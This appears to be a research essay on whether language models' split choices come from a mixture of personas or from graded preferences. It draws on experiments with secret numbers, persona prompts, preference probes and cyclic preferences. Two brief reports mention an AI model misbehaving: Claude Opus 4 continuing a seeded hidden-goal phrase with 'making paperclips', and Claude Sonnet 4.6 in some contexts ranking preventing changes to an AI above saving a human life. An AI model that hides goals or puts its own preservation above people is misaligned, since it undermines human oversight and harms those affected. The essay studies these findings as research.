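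Some preferences may also be common to all of a model's personas. In one experiment from the same post, a user's message promised the model a pleasant task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails, then broke off before giving the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent, even though it was writing the user's words and not the Assistant's. Across many versions of this test, the model Anthropic built Sonnet 4.5 from typically gave the two results about equal probability. One explanation in the post is that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes. If so, a large majority for A could reflect a trait that all the personas share.

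### The mixture as a formula

Let c be the conversation so far, z a persona, and w(z | c) the weight of that persona. On the mixture reading, the probability of A is

P(A | c) = Σ w(z | c) × P(A | c, z),

where the sum runs over all the personas. Kang and colleagues use the same formula for human speakers, with an integral instead of a sum. They describe it as choosing a possible speaker and then writing what that speaker would say.

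When new text e appears in the conversation, Bayes' rule updates the weights:

w(z | c, e) = w(z | c) × P(e | c, z) / P(e | c).

A persona gains weight if it was more likely than the mixture as a whole to produce the new text.

Suppose persona X has a weight of 0.7 and always chooses A, while persona Y has a weight of 0.3 and always chooses B. Before choosing, the model answers another question about whether you should tell a friend an unwelcome truth. X says yes 90 percent of the time and Y 20 percent.

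1. The overall probability of a yes is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.
2. After a yes, X's weight is 0.63/0.69, so A's share rises to 91 percent.
3. After a no, X's weight is 0.07/0.31, so A's share falls to 23 percent.

Averaged over both answers, A's share is still 0.63 + 0.07 = 70 percent. If the model said yes and then gave another answer just as typical of X, A's share would reach 98 percent. The formula uses only the text, so a yes that a researcher typed into the model's turn would change the weights as much as a yes the model generated itself.

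Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, describe a case in which this formula is exact. In that case, each training sequence comes from a hidden source chosen at random beforehand, and the model predicts the sequences as well as possible. Real models only approximate this, and some of the sources in the paper's experiments were as simple as a biased coin. For a chatbot trained on text from the web, the formula is a hypothesis.

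If a model chooses option A in 70 percent of samples, that percentage alone cannot show whether different personas produced different samples, because many mixtures of personas fit it. For example, two equally common personas could choose A 90 and 50 percent of the time. The hypothesis can be tested only by checking whether a mixture correctly predicts how answers change during a conversation, or whether the same few personas can account for choices between many pairs of options.

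### Why no persona is chosen before the first token

All runs of the same prompt share one internal state until the software samples the first token. The software therefore doesn't randomly pick persona X or Y to answer at the start of each run, although the formula might suggest this. If persona Y is active in the shared state, it is active in all hundred runs, including the seventy that produce an A.

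Models store intermediate results in the key-value cache as they read. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, explain that the cache can't hold a hidden choice, because everything in it is calculated from the tokens and the model's fixed parameters, and the only randomness comes from how the software picks tokens. If a model "decides" on something without writing it, no record of the decision remains.

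*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which a user asks a model to think of a number from 1 to 10, and the conversation continues at temperature 0 until the user asks for the number. Only the final reply is sampled, so it might be 3 in one run and 7 in another. The runs were identical up to that point, so the model can't have chosen different numbers earlier. This argument rules out only differences between runs, so a model could still lean towards 7, or towards one persona, in every run.

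A transcript may not show whether a choice was made early. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated two hosts of a game in which a player guesses a five-digit number and learns how many digits are right. One host picked a number at the start. The other had no number and answered each guess as if it had just picked one at random from those that fit all its earlier answers. The player needed 5.92 guesses on average with either host, and any given transcript is equally likely with both.

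The same holds for personas. If a program drew X or Y before each conversation, the answers would be yes and then A in 0.7 × 0.9 = 63 percent of conversations. A model that only updates its weights on X and Y would say yes in 69 percent of conversations and then choose A in 91 percent of those, which also comes to 63 percent. It is therefore convenient to calculate as if each run had a persona from the start, even though nothing in the model matches this assumption.

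### Experiments with secret choices

Personas are hard to observe, but guessing games offer a simpler test of whether a model can retain a choice it has not written down. Shkolnikov showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked which option they had chosen, the models spread their answers over all ten. If the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, they assigned that option a probability of about 99.9 percent. Shkolnikov also let a model name an option at random and left this answer in the conversation. The model's later answers favoured the same option in about 99 percent of cases.

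These results explain an earlier finding by Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. They had models secretly choose one of ten numbers or objects and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, they asked the model to reveal its choice in a separate copy of the conversation. GPT-4o's answer changed in 43 percent of turns with numbers and 23 percent of turns with objects. Luo and colleagues interpreted this as drift in the model's internal belief.

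Shkolnikov found similar changes when the conversation contained no secret choice, and almost none when it contained one. The changes in the first case cannot be drift from an earlier choice, because the model had not made one. Sampling is not needed to explain the changes either, since Luo and colleagues ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 0. Each new question and answer changed the text, and so changed which option the model favoured when asked.

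In 2025, Huang, Sun and colleagues tested 17 models without requiring them to name their choice (*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, 2026). They told each model to think of a number from 1 to 10, inserted a reply claiming it had done so, and asked whether the number was 1. In separate conversations they asked about 2, 3 and so on, with 200 trials for each number. If a model had a number in mind and answered honestly, the shares of yes answers for the ten numbers would add up to 1, whichever numbers it favoured.

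For eleven of the models, the total was below 0.05. They almost always answered no to every number, although one of the ten had to be right. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.09, close to the expected 1, but its total was 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 and 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20. Even a total of exactly 1 would not prove that a model had a number in mind, because well-calibrated guesses would produce it too.

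Huang and colleagues also had two models think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about its size, weight and other properties. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, and GPT-4o in 86.5 percent of them. Most of the contradictions must have a cause other than the one the researchers give, the lack of a stable hidden object, because GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 79 percent of games when they told it at every step which object it was, and in 72.5 percent when they also gave it the correct rankings of the objects.

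Their last experiment used a magic trick. The model had to think of four numbers, set one aside, and shuffle and discard the rest until one remained. That number should always match the one set aside. Without written reasoning, success rates ranged from 0 to 26 percent. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, succeeded in all 150 trials, and o3-mini in 97 percent. The earlier replies in the conversation were scripted, so these two models may have made up the four numbers only at the end and worked through the steps in their written reasoning.

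Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that if a program sees only the public conversation, and two secret words still fit it, the program has the same probabilities for its next reply whichever word is supposed to be the secret. It therefore can't be sure to give the right reply for both. To test models, they stopped a game of Hangman, made several copies of it, asked for the word in one copy and asked about other possible words in the rest. Ordinary chat models failed regardless of size, while models that could keep private notes between turns passed much more often.

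ChatGPT Voice, a widely used product, behaves in the same way. Kocakir and Ugurdag played their number game with it five times in November 2026. Each time, it claimed to have a number and contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh answers. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but it rejected that guess.

### What can differ between two runs?

People who call a model a mixture of personas may be talking about its training, its internal representations, or what happens as it writes. Only the last meaning allows the persona to differ between runs of the same prompt.

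| Claim | What would support it | Can the persona differ between runs? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights describe what training taught the model | The model's shares match the mix of speakers in its training data | No, the weights are the same at the start of every run |
| The model represents several personas at once | Its activations contain several personas, and changing their strength changes the shares | No, the activations are the same at the start of every run |
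| Sampled text commits a run to one persona | After some text, the model's other answers fit a single persona | Yes, once the runs contain different text |

If the weights only describe training, the 70 percent is a learned statistic. It might mean that about 70 percent of the people who could plausibly have written the conversation would choose A. Every run then uses the same statistic, and the random draw at the end determines which letter the model outputs.

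There is some evidence that models represent personas internally and that these representations influence what they write. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extracted activation patterns for many character types. They found a direction that measures how strongly a model is in its usual Assistant mode, and pushing the activations away from it made models more likely to identify as something else. According to *The Persona Selection Model*, the same direction exists before a model is trained as an assistant. These results don't show that a model holds X at 70 percent strength and Y at 30 percent just before it answers.

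Text already in a reply can bring out a particular character. In an example from *The Persona Selection Model*, researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", the stock goal of dangerous AI systems in thought experiments. When a model writes its own reasoning, it samples such openings itself, so they can differ from run to run.

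A calculation shows how quickly this could separate the runs. Suppose X writes about fairness in 80 percent of its sentences and about cost in 20 percent, while Y does the reverse. The weights start at 0.7 and 0.3, and each sentence updates them.

| Sentences of reasoning | Runs in which one persona has over 95% of the weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 10 | 94% |

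A's overall share is 70 percent in every row. After ten sentences, most runs are almost certain to end in A or almost certain to end in B, and a single persona accounts for the answer in each of them. A persona mixture therefore predicts reasoning traces that end in near-certainty, but such traces don't prove that there is a mixture.

When a model answers with one letter, it writes no text before the choice, so it can commit to a persona only after choosing. Differences in persona between runs therefore can't explain the one-letter shares that Mazeika and colleagues collected. Once the letter B is in the conversation, it becomes evidence for persona Y, and the model may go on to defend B as Y would. When Shkolnikov asked models to explain a choice that sampling had produced, their explanations fitted that choice, whichever it was. A convincing defence of B can therefore mislead a researcher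 who asks for reasons, because it isn't evidence that a persona preferring B was present before the answer.

A model can also commit to a choice without committing to a persona. In Shkolnikov's game, the models stuck to a randomly chosen number in about 99 percent of cases, and no character with its own values was involved. And a model can depart from its own reasoning. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, but began its reply with "No" before correcting itself.

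A persona can remain in later turns only if the text that established it stays in the context. Kang and colleagues write that if a prompt gives a simulated person only a few traits, separate runs will add different ones, so a researcher who wants to continue with the same person has to put the new traits into the context. Kocakir and Ugurdag report that many services delete a model's hidden reasoning after each turn, while newer Claude models keep it by default.

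Deleting the reasoning can undo much of the commitment to one persona. Suppose X starts with a weight of 70 percent and Y with 30 percent, and that X chooses B 10 percent of the time and Y 80 percent. In one run, the reasoning raises Y's weight to 98 percent, and the model answers B. If the service then deletes the reasoning, the next turn starts with only the question and the letter B. Y's weight falls to 0.24/0.31, or 77 percent, which leaves almost a one-in-four chance that the user continues the conversation with X.

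## How firm are choices once the persona is fixed?

If a 70–30 split between A and B comes from a mixture of firm personas, answers should become more consistent when a researcher fixes the persona. Persona X alone should choose A almost every time, and persona Y alone should almost always choose B. The same prediction applies to one-letter answers, even though no single run has its own persona, because the mixture formula treats the 70 percent as an average over personas. If the split instead reflects a graded preference, there is no general reason to expect more consistent answers. Researchers usually fix a persona by describing it in the prompt, and several 2026 studies measured how much a model's answers still vary after that.

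### Dividing the variance of a choice

Score a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as 0. If A's share is p, the variance of the score is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for a 70–30 split. Suppose persona z has weight w_z and chooses A with probability p_z. Then

p(1 − p) = Σ w_z (p_z − p)² + Σ w_z p_z(1 − p_z).

The first sum is the variance between personas, and the second is the average variance within them. The variance between reasoning traces has the same formula, with traces in place of personas. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the between-persona variance divided by the total variance. It is 0 if all personas have the same choice shares and 1 if each persona always gives the same answer.

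| Personas behind a 70–30 split | Variance between personas | Variance within personas | ICC | Chance that two answers from one persona match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All choose A 70% of the time | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 58% |
| Two equally common personas choose A 90% and 50% of the time | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 66% |
| One with 72% of the weight chooses A 95% of the time, the other 5% | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 90.5% |
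| One with 70% of the weight always chooses A, the other never | 0.21 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Having few answers per persona can inflate the ICC. Suppose a researcher gives a model a hundred irrelevant names and asks the question ten times under each, and the true share of A answers is always 70 percent. The observed shares still vary by chance, with a variance of 0.21/10 = 0.021. This is a tenth of the total variance of individual answers, so a naive calculation gives an ICC of 0.10 instead of 0. Standard estimators subtract this chance variance.

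The ICC also depends on which personas the researcher picks. Choosing personas that differ more from one another raises it, even if each persona's own answers vary just as much. A high ICC for a set of invented characters is therefore weak evidence about the characters a model might adopt by itself.

### Self-ratings and writing style

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a description of an adult with low, moderate or high ADHD symptoms, or no description. In 3,473 separate conversations, the models wrote about a typical workday and filled in a symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. The assigned persona accounted for 92.3 percent of the variance in these self-ratings. The choice of model accounted for 0.3 percent and the wording of the prompt for 0.5 percent, which left 6.8 percent unexplained.

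The 92 percent partly reflects how far apart the personas were, with average scores of 1.2 for the low persona and 29 for the high one. If the gap had been half as large and the other variance had stayed the same, the personas would have accounted for about 75 percent of the variance.

Part of the unexplained 6.8 percent comes from prompt formats affecting personas differently, rather than from variation between identical runs. Describing symptoms with numbers instead of prose lowered the moderate persona's average score from 21.1 to 15.1 but raised the high persona's from 28.2 to 30.1. The statistical model assumes that a format shifts every persona's score equally, so this difference counts as unexplained.

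The conversations without a description offer a more direct check of the mixture prediction. The table shows the standard deviation of the self-ratings.

| Model | No persona | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6.28 | 1.42 | 3.75 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.83 | 0.14 | 5.25 | 1.55 |
| GPT 5.1 | 1.24 | 2.06 | 3.38 | 2.10 |
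| GPT OSS 120B | 0.92 | 1.46 | 4.25 | 1.29 |
| Grok 4.1 | 3.53 | 0.91 | 3.79 | 1.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.72 | 1.95 |

The mixture reading predicts that ratings become more consistent once the persona is fixed, but only DeepSeek's clearly did so under all three personas. Claude's ratings hardly varied even without a persona. The other five models' ratings varied more under the moderate persona than without one. Some of that increase is due to wording, because the persona columns combine three prompt formats. The low column is also hard to interpret, since scores close to zero have little room to vary.

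The prompt had just described the traits being rated, so these ratings mainly show that the models can repeat a description consistently. In 18-turn conversations, the high persona's self-rating stayed at about 28. But when three language models rated the persona's symptoms from its writing alone, the average score fell from 17.5 after 6 turns to 14.0 after 18.

Writing style is much less consistent. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 1,144 personas from 26 attributes, such as age, country and hobbies, and had eight models write three self-introductions for each. The average ICC across seven language features ranged from 0.17 for MiniMax-M2-Her, where 83 percent of the variation in style was between introductions by the same persona, to 0.51 for Qwen3-4B. The four models trained for role-play had the lowest values, from 0.17 to 0.28. These figures don't count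 against firm preferences, because a persona can phrase its introduction differently each time and still make the same choices.

Xiao and colleagues also had the personas rate 131 ethical scenarios on a five-point scale. Qwen3-4B gave 17 of the scenarios the same rating under every persona, and the assigned political ideology explained at most 0.5 percent of the variance in any model's ratings. A model's answers can therefore be firm under every persona because the persona doesn't affect them.

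### Survey answers and over-determination

Survey answers are closer to choices, because the model has to pick one of several options. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas, each from one European Social Survey participant's answers. Each persona's description listed 31 attributes, including country, age, education and 21 personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each persona.

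Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini the questions three times for each of 1,000 of the personas to measure variation between runs. The average intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance due to differences between personas, was 0.825, and 70.5 percent of the pairs of repeated answers matched exactly. If a 70–30 choice came from a mixture of two personas with opposite preferences, and its variance split the same way, each persona would choose its favourite option about 96 percent of the time.

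The question about interest in politics had the lowest ICC, at 0.645, even though 92 percent of its repeated answers matched. In the main study, GPT-5-mini had answered "Quite interested" for 89 percent of personas. Personas differed so little that a few changed answers made up a large part of the variance.

The variance between GPT-5-mini's repeated answers was 0.098 times the variance among the real participants' answers. The 31 attributes left 0.808 of the human variance unexplained, so the model's variance between runs was about 12 percent of that unexplained variance. This compares one persona's repeated answers with differences among many people who fit the same description, so it does not show how much one person's answers would vary if they were asked again.

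The attributes explained 19 percent of the variance in the human answers, but 73 percent in GPT-5-mini's and 70 percent in Gemini's. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, meaning that the description determines the model's answer much more strongly than it determines a real person's. The models relied heavily on attributes that resembled the question. On a question about personal responsibility for climate change, how much the person valued caring for nature accounted for 62 percent of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 25 percent in people's.

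Xiao and colleagues found a similar exaggeration in personality questionnaires. In seven of their eight models, personas with high and low levels of a trait differed by 4 to 14 standard deviations on average. Differences between groups of people are usually no more than half a standard deviation.

The main problem with testing the mixture reading by naming personas is over-determination, where the description itself makes the choice nearly certain. Suppose a model has a single graded preference for A, with no personas behind it and a log-odds gap of 0.85, which gives a 70–30 split. Describing an adventurous person adds 4 to the gap and raises A's share to 99 percent. Describing a cautious person subtracts 4 and lowers A's share to 4 percent. The choice becomes nearly certain under both descriptions, although neither persona played any part in the original split.

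The researcher could average the two prompted shares with weights of 69 and 31 percent and get the original 70 percent, but this would prove nothing, since suitable weights exist for any two shares on either side of 70 percent. The result would be more informative if the same weights also predicted the model's unprompted choices on other questions.

In another experiment, Suchecki and Florès took each question and deleted from the persona descriptions the three attributes that best predicted GPT-5-mini's answers. The total variance of the answers fell from 0.613 to 0.428 of the human variance, while the unexplained part hardly changed, from 0.186 to 0.198. If the model had filled the gaps with different traits in different runs, the total should have stayed about the same and the unexplained part should have grown.

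The model's answers look more like typical answers for what remains of the persona description than answers based on randomly chosen values for the missing traits. But the evidence is indirect, because the model answered only once per persona in each condition, so the unexplained variance combines randomness between runs with errors in the prediction formula.

Choices that stay split under a persona prompt don't refute the mixture reading either, because the prompt may not specify the trait that matters for the choice. Even basic facts about a persona can be unstable. In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) questioned eight groups of persona agents about their lives, then repeated early questions about facts such as year of birth and number of children. No group matched 63 real people on a score that combined this test with two other consistency checks. The study did not cover preferences.

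### Do personas share a representation of what they prefer?

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) showed a model pairs of tasks and let it choose which one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included maths problems, ordinary chatbot requests and harmful requests. They fitted a utility for each task from these choices, using the method of Mazeika and colleagues. They then trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the model's activations as it finished reading a task. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 for Qwen 3.5 122B.

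The probe corresponds to a direction in the model's activations that Gilg and colleagues call the preference vector. To test whether other personas also use this vector, they prompted Gemma to adopt six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker who avoids effort and an evil character who enjoys cruelty. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the default Assistant's. If the probe detected only what the Assistant likes, its predictions should also have correlated at about −0.15 with the evil persona's utilities, but the correlation was +0.24.

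The researchers also trained a probe on each persona and tested it on all the others. In all 42 combinations, the probe predicted the test persona's utilities better than the training persona's utilities did. The personas therefore seem to share part of the representation, but not all of it, because each probe's predictions still leaned towards the persona it was trained on.

The vector also affects Gemma's choices. Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations for one task's text and subtracted it from those for the other. The default Assistant chose a task 1 percent of the time when steered most strongly against it and 99 percent of the time when steered most strongly towards it. Over the same range, the average for the six other personas rose from about 5 to 95 percent. Even the evil persona chose harmless tasks when steered towards them.

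There are several limits to this result:

- In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, the same intervention had almost no effect on Qwen.
- Probes barely transferred between the default Qwen and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist, with correlations of −0.10 and +0.05.
- Removing the direction from Gemma's activations left 98 to 99 percent of its choices unchanged, so the model must have other ways to reach them.

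If each persona had a completely separate system for evaluating tasks, a 70–30 split could reflect how often each system was in control. In Gemma, several personas share at least part of this system, and the persona prompt changes how highly each task scores. This fits a graded preference within each persona, but it also fits a mixture of personas that share part of the system.

The experiment does not show how firm any persona's choices are. The fitted utilities have no common scale across personas, so they can't show whether the evil persona chooses a task 70 or 99 percent of the time. The steering results are averages over 150 pairs of tasks. A 70 percent average could mean a 70–30 split on every pair, or a firm choice for the favoured task on seven pairs out of ten and against it on the other three.

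A model may also fail to adopt the persona in its prompt. When asked what makes a meaningful life, Gemma refused to play the evil character and praised empathy instead. It answered in character only after the researchers added the preference vector to its activations.

### Changing the task instead of the persona

Trhlik and colleagues changed the task without telling the model who to be. They placed the same choices in a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or gave no context. Across five models, changing the context had a significant effect on country choices in 111 of 300 comparisons, ranging from 15 of 60 for Llama 3.1 8B to 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Rewording the question had a significant effect in only 3 of 30 comparisons on Llama 3.3 70B.

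A second experiment covered 50 outcomes, such as saving a life or receiving money. The overall rankings were very similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but about 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video blog script and for none in the other contexts.

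Relative to their own averages, all five models favoured richer "Global North" countries more when asked without any context, and "Global South" countries more in the video blog script. The no-context result was therefore not an average of the others, and a split measured with a bare question may not represent how the model chooses when it is writing something.

These shifts could come from personas, since a video blog and a news article suggest different authors. They could also come from a single graded preference for whatever suits the task. Only the persona explanation predicts that individual choices should become firmer when a context narrows the range of likely personas. Trhlik and colleagues tested only whether the choices shifted, but they have published more than 1.2 million choices, so other researchers could check whether they also became firmer.

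### What about the default Assistant?

None of these six studies directly tests whether the default Assistant chooses more consistently when its persona is fixed. A researcher could test this by taking questions on which the unprompted model splits about 70–30, fixing one version of the Assistant without describing the preference in question, and measuring the split again.

Gilg and colleagues came closest to testing this when they added the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." to Gemma's prompt and remeasured its utilities on 200 tasks. The new utilities correlated at 0.975 with the unprompted ones, so naming the default persona hardly changed the ranking of the tasks. The split of choices between two tasks could still have changed a lot, because a correlation ignores the scale of the utilities. The added sentence also names the Assistant in general, while the mixture reading is about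 differences between versions of the Assistant.

Researchers may be able to fix the persona without describing it. Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties models only loosely to the Assistant persona. Models often drifted towards other characters in conversations about their own nature or with emotionally vulnerable users. Keeping their activations within a fixed range along the Assistant direction stabilised their behaviour. Researchers could repeat a set of 70–30 questions under this restriction, which would avoid giving the model a description that hints at the answer. They would also need to test a similar restriction along a random direction, because any change to the activations could by itself sharpen the answer probabilities.

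## Can coherent personas add up to a cyclic preference?

A mixture of personas can produce a cyclic preference even if every persona ranks the options consistently. In such a cycle, the model usually chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. No single ranking of the three options fits these majorities, so the model seems to have no coherent preference. The table shows an example with three personas.

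| Ranking, best first | Weight | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | 30% | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | 30% | A | C | C |
| Pooled share | | A: 70% | B: 70% | C: 60% |

This is the voting paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Chawla and colleagues trace it to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections. AI developers can run into it when they use many people's judgments to train a reward model, which scores a language model's responses. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that such scores can represent the raters' majority preferences only if those preferences contain no cycle.

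The rankings that produce a cycle can all belong to one character. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine an academic who always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking of the meeting places changes with the day. Over many weeks her choices form a cycle, in which she picks each place over the next in two-thirds of cases, although she follows one sensible rule. A cycle in a model's choices could likewise come from one persona that attends to different things in different answers.

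*Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) argued that preferences based on many criteria can be expected to be cyclic. Suppose that price ranks the options A, B, C, quality ranks them B, C, A, and speed ranks them C, A, B. A chooser that picks one criterion at random each time will choose A over B 67 percent of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. These shares rise to 100 percent for a chooser that always takes the option in each pair that ranks higher on two of the three criteria. This second chooser is not a mixture of rankings, because its preferences are cyclic every time.

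### How strong can the cycle be?

A mixture of transitive personas can produce cyclic preferences only up to a limit. The statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C", and "C is better than A" form such a cycle.

1. No ranking makes all three true, because together they form a cycle.
2. No ranking makes all three false, because that would form the reverse cycle.
3. Every ranking therefore makes either one or two of them true. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB make two true, and the other three make one true.
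4. The pooled shares add up to the average number of true statements, weighted by how common each ranking is. Their sum must therefore lie between 1 and 2.

Since P(C over A) = 1 − P(A over C), the upper limit can also be written as

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

This is the triangle inequality. The shares in the opening example reach the limit exactly, with 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2. Three 70–30 splits in a cycle would add up to 2.1, so no mixture of transitive personas can produce them. If all three shares are equal, each can be at most 66.7 percent.

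A cycle of three 70–30 splits requires at least 10 percent of the answers to come from personas whose own preferences are cyclic. All three statements are true of a cyclic persona, but at most two are true of a transitive one. If a fraction q of the answers comes from cyclic personas, the three probabilities therefore sum to at most 2 + q. In three 70–30 splits they sum to 2.1, so q must be at least 0.1.

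All this assumes that the personas have the same weights in every comparison. That is a strong assumption for a language model, because each pair of options is a different prompt, and the prompt can affect the weights. Suppose one persona ranks the options ABC and another ranks them CBA. If the first has 70 percent of the weight when the question is about A and B or about B and C, but only 30 percent when it is about A and C, the model will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 0.7. These probabilities sum to 2.1. A sum above 2 therefore rules out transitive personas only if their weights are fixed.

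Temperature can also raise the sum above the limit. If the model answers with one letter, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes shares of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 to about 0.845, 0.845 and 0.69, which raises their sum from 2 to 2.38. Greedy decoding makes each share 1, so the sum is 3. The triangle inequality is therefore a fair test only at a temperature of 1 and without truncation.

Pooling has the opposite problem. If the shares for every wording satisfy the triangle inequality, so does their average, but the average can also satisfy it when none of them do. For example, a model might always follow one cycle under one wording and the reverse cycle under another. The pooled shares are then all 50 percent, which a mixture of transitive personas could also produce. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, the pooled choices of four out of five models fitted a mixture of rankings,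 but only 13 of the 60 separate sets did.

### Did Tversky's gamblers have cyclic preferences?

Psychologists have debated for decades whether cycles in human choices show cyclic preferences. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) counted a person as preferring one option to another if they chose it more than half the time. On this definition, preferences are transitive only if the majority choices are, a condition called weak stochastic transitivity.

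Tversky used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. He expected some people to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to take the better chance when the gambles were far apart. From 18 students, he selected eight who had shown this pattern in a preliminary session. Each then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, and six violated weak stochastic transitivity.

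Regenwetter and colleagues object that this definition confuses preferences that vary with preferences that are cyclic. Under that definition, the model in the opening example would count as intransitive even though all its personas are transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues propose testing the triangle inequality instead.

One of Tversky's participants seems to fail this test too, having chosen the first gamble over the third 70 percent of the time, the third over the fifth 60 percent of the time, and the fifth over the first 85 percent of the time. These shares add up to 2.15. But with 20 choices per pair, the standard error of the sum is about 0.17, so the excess over 2 could easily be due to chance. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the triangle inequalities for this student together, the p-value was 0.34. Only one of the eight students violated them significantly.

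Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 sets of choices, both from the same student, violated the triangle inequalities significantly at the 5 percent level. Chance alone would produce two or three such violations.

Other replications have had mixed results. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found that many people violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. *Risky decision making* cites three studies that failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern, including the one by Regenwetter and colleagues. Even a reliable violation of weak stochastic transitivity would be compatible with a mixture of transitive rankings, as long as the shares around each cycle add up to no more than 2.

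Counting cycles among individual answers would also be a mistake. Suppose 70 percent of a model's answers come from a persona that ranks the options ABC and 30 percent from one that ranks them CBA. If a researcher asks about each pair in a separate conversation, the three answers form a cycle 21 percent of the time, although neither persona is cyclic. Regenwetter and colleagues found up to 55 cyclic triples out of 100 in sets of choices that did not significantly violate the triangle inequalities. The two sets that did violate them had only 29 and 46 cyclic triples.

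Language models suit this test better than people in one respect: it assumes a fresh random draw from the mixture for every choice, as Birnbaum (2011) notes in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*. People may remember earlier choices or stay in the same frame of mind, but a model in a fresh conversation has no such memory. The test still needs many answers. If three pairs in a cycle each have a true split of 70–30, it takes about 250 answers per pair to put the expected sum of 2.1 two standard errors above the limit.

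### Random utility and firm rankings are the same model

No set of choice shares can distinguish random utility, which might be read as graded preference, from a mixture of firm rankings, which might be read as a mixture of personas. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a companion paper by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, states Block and Marschak's 1960 result that a set of choice shares fits some random-utility model exactly when it fits some mixture of rankings.

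The proof is short in both directions:

1. In a random-utility model, every option has some utility at each moment, and ties have zero probability. Sorting the options by utility gives a ranking. The probability of that ranking is the probability that the utilities fall in that order, and A's share against B is the total probability of the rankings that put A first.
2. To turn a mixture of rankings into a random-utility model, draw a ranking at random and give its top option a utility of 3, the next 2 and the last 1. A then has the higher utility exactly when the ranking puts A above B.

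Even the Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of graded preference, is equivalent to a mixture of firm personas. If A beats B and B beats C, each 70% of the time, the Gumbel noise described earlier produces each ranking with the following probability.

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 43.4% |
| B, A, C | 22.5% |
| A, C, B | 18.6% |
| C, A, B | 8.0% |
| B, C, A | 4.1% |
| C, B, A | 3.4% |

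Six personas with these rankings and weights would produce exactly the shares that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, including 84.5 percent for A over C. Choice shares can therefore distinguish a mixture of rankings only from narrower models, such as independent-noise models, which give each option a fixed score plus independent noise from the same distribution. These models are also mixtures of rankings, but the scores and noise determine their weights, while a mixture of personas can have any weights.

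Terminology can hide this. Chawla and colleagues use "random utility" only for models with independent, identically distributed noise, so they reject only this narrower family. Their alternative is a random-utility model in Block and Marschak's sense.

### What does each violation rule out?

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) ranks the main conditions on choice shares by strength and matches each one to a family of models. Suppose A beats B in 90 percent of choices and B beats C in 70 percent. The table shows what each of these conditions, and also the triangle inequality, then requires of A's share against C.

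| Condition | A's share against C | What a violation rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule | Exactly 95.5% | The Bradley–Terry model |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 90% | All independent-noise models |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least 70% | Thurstone's model, even with unequal variances |
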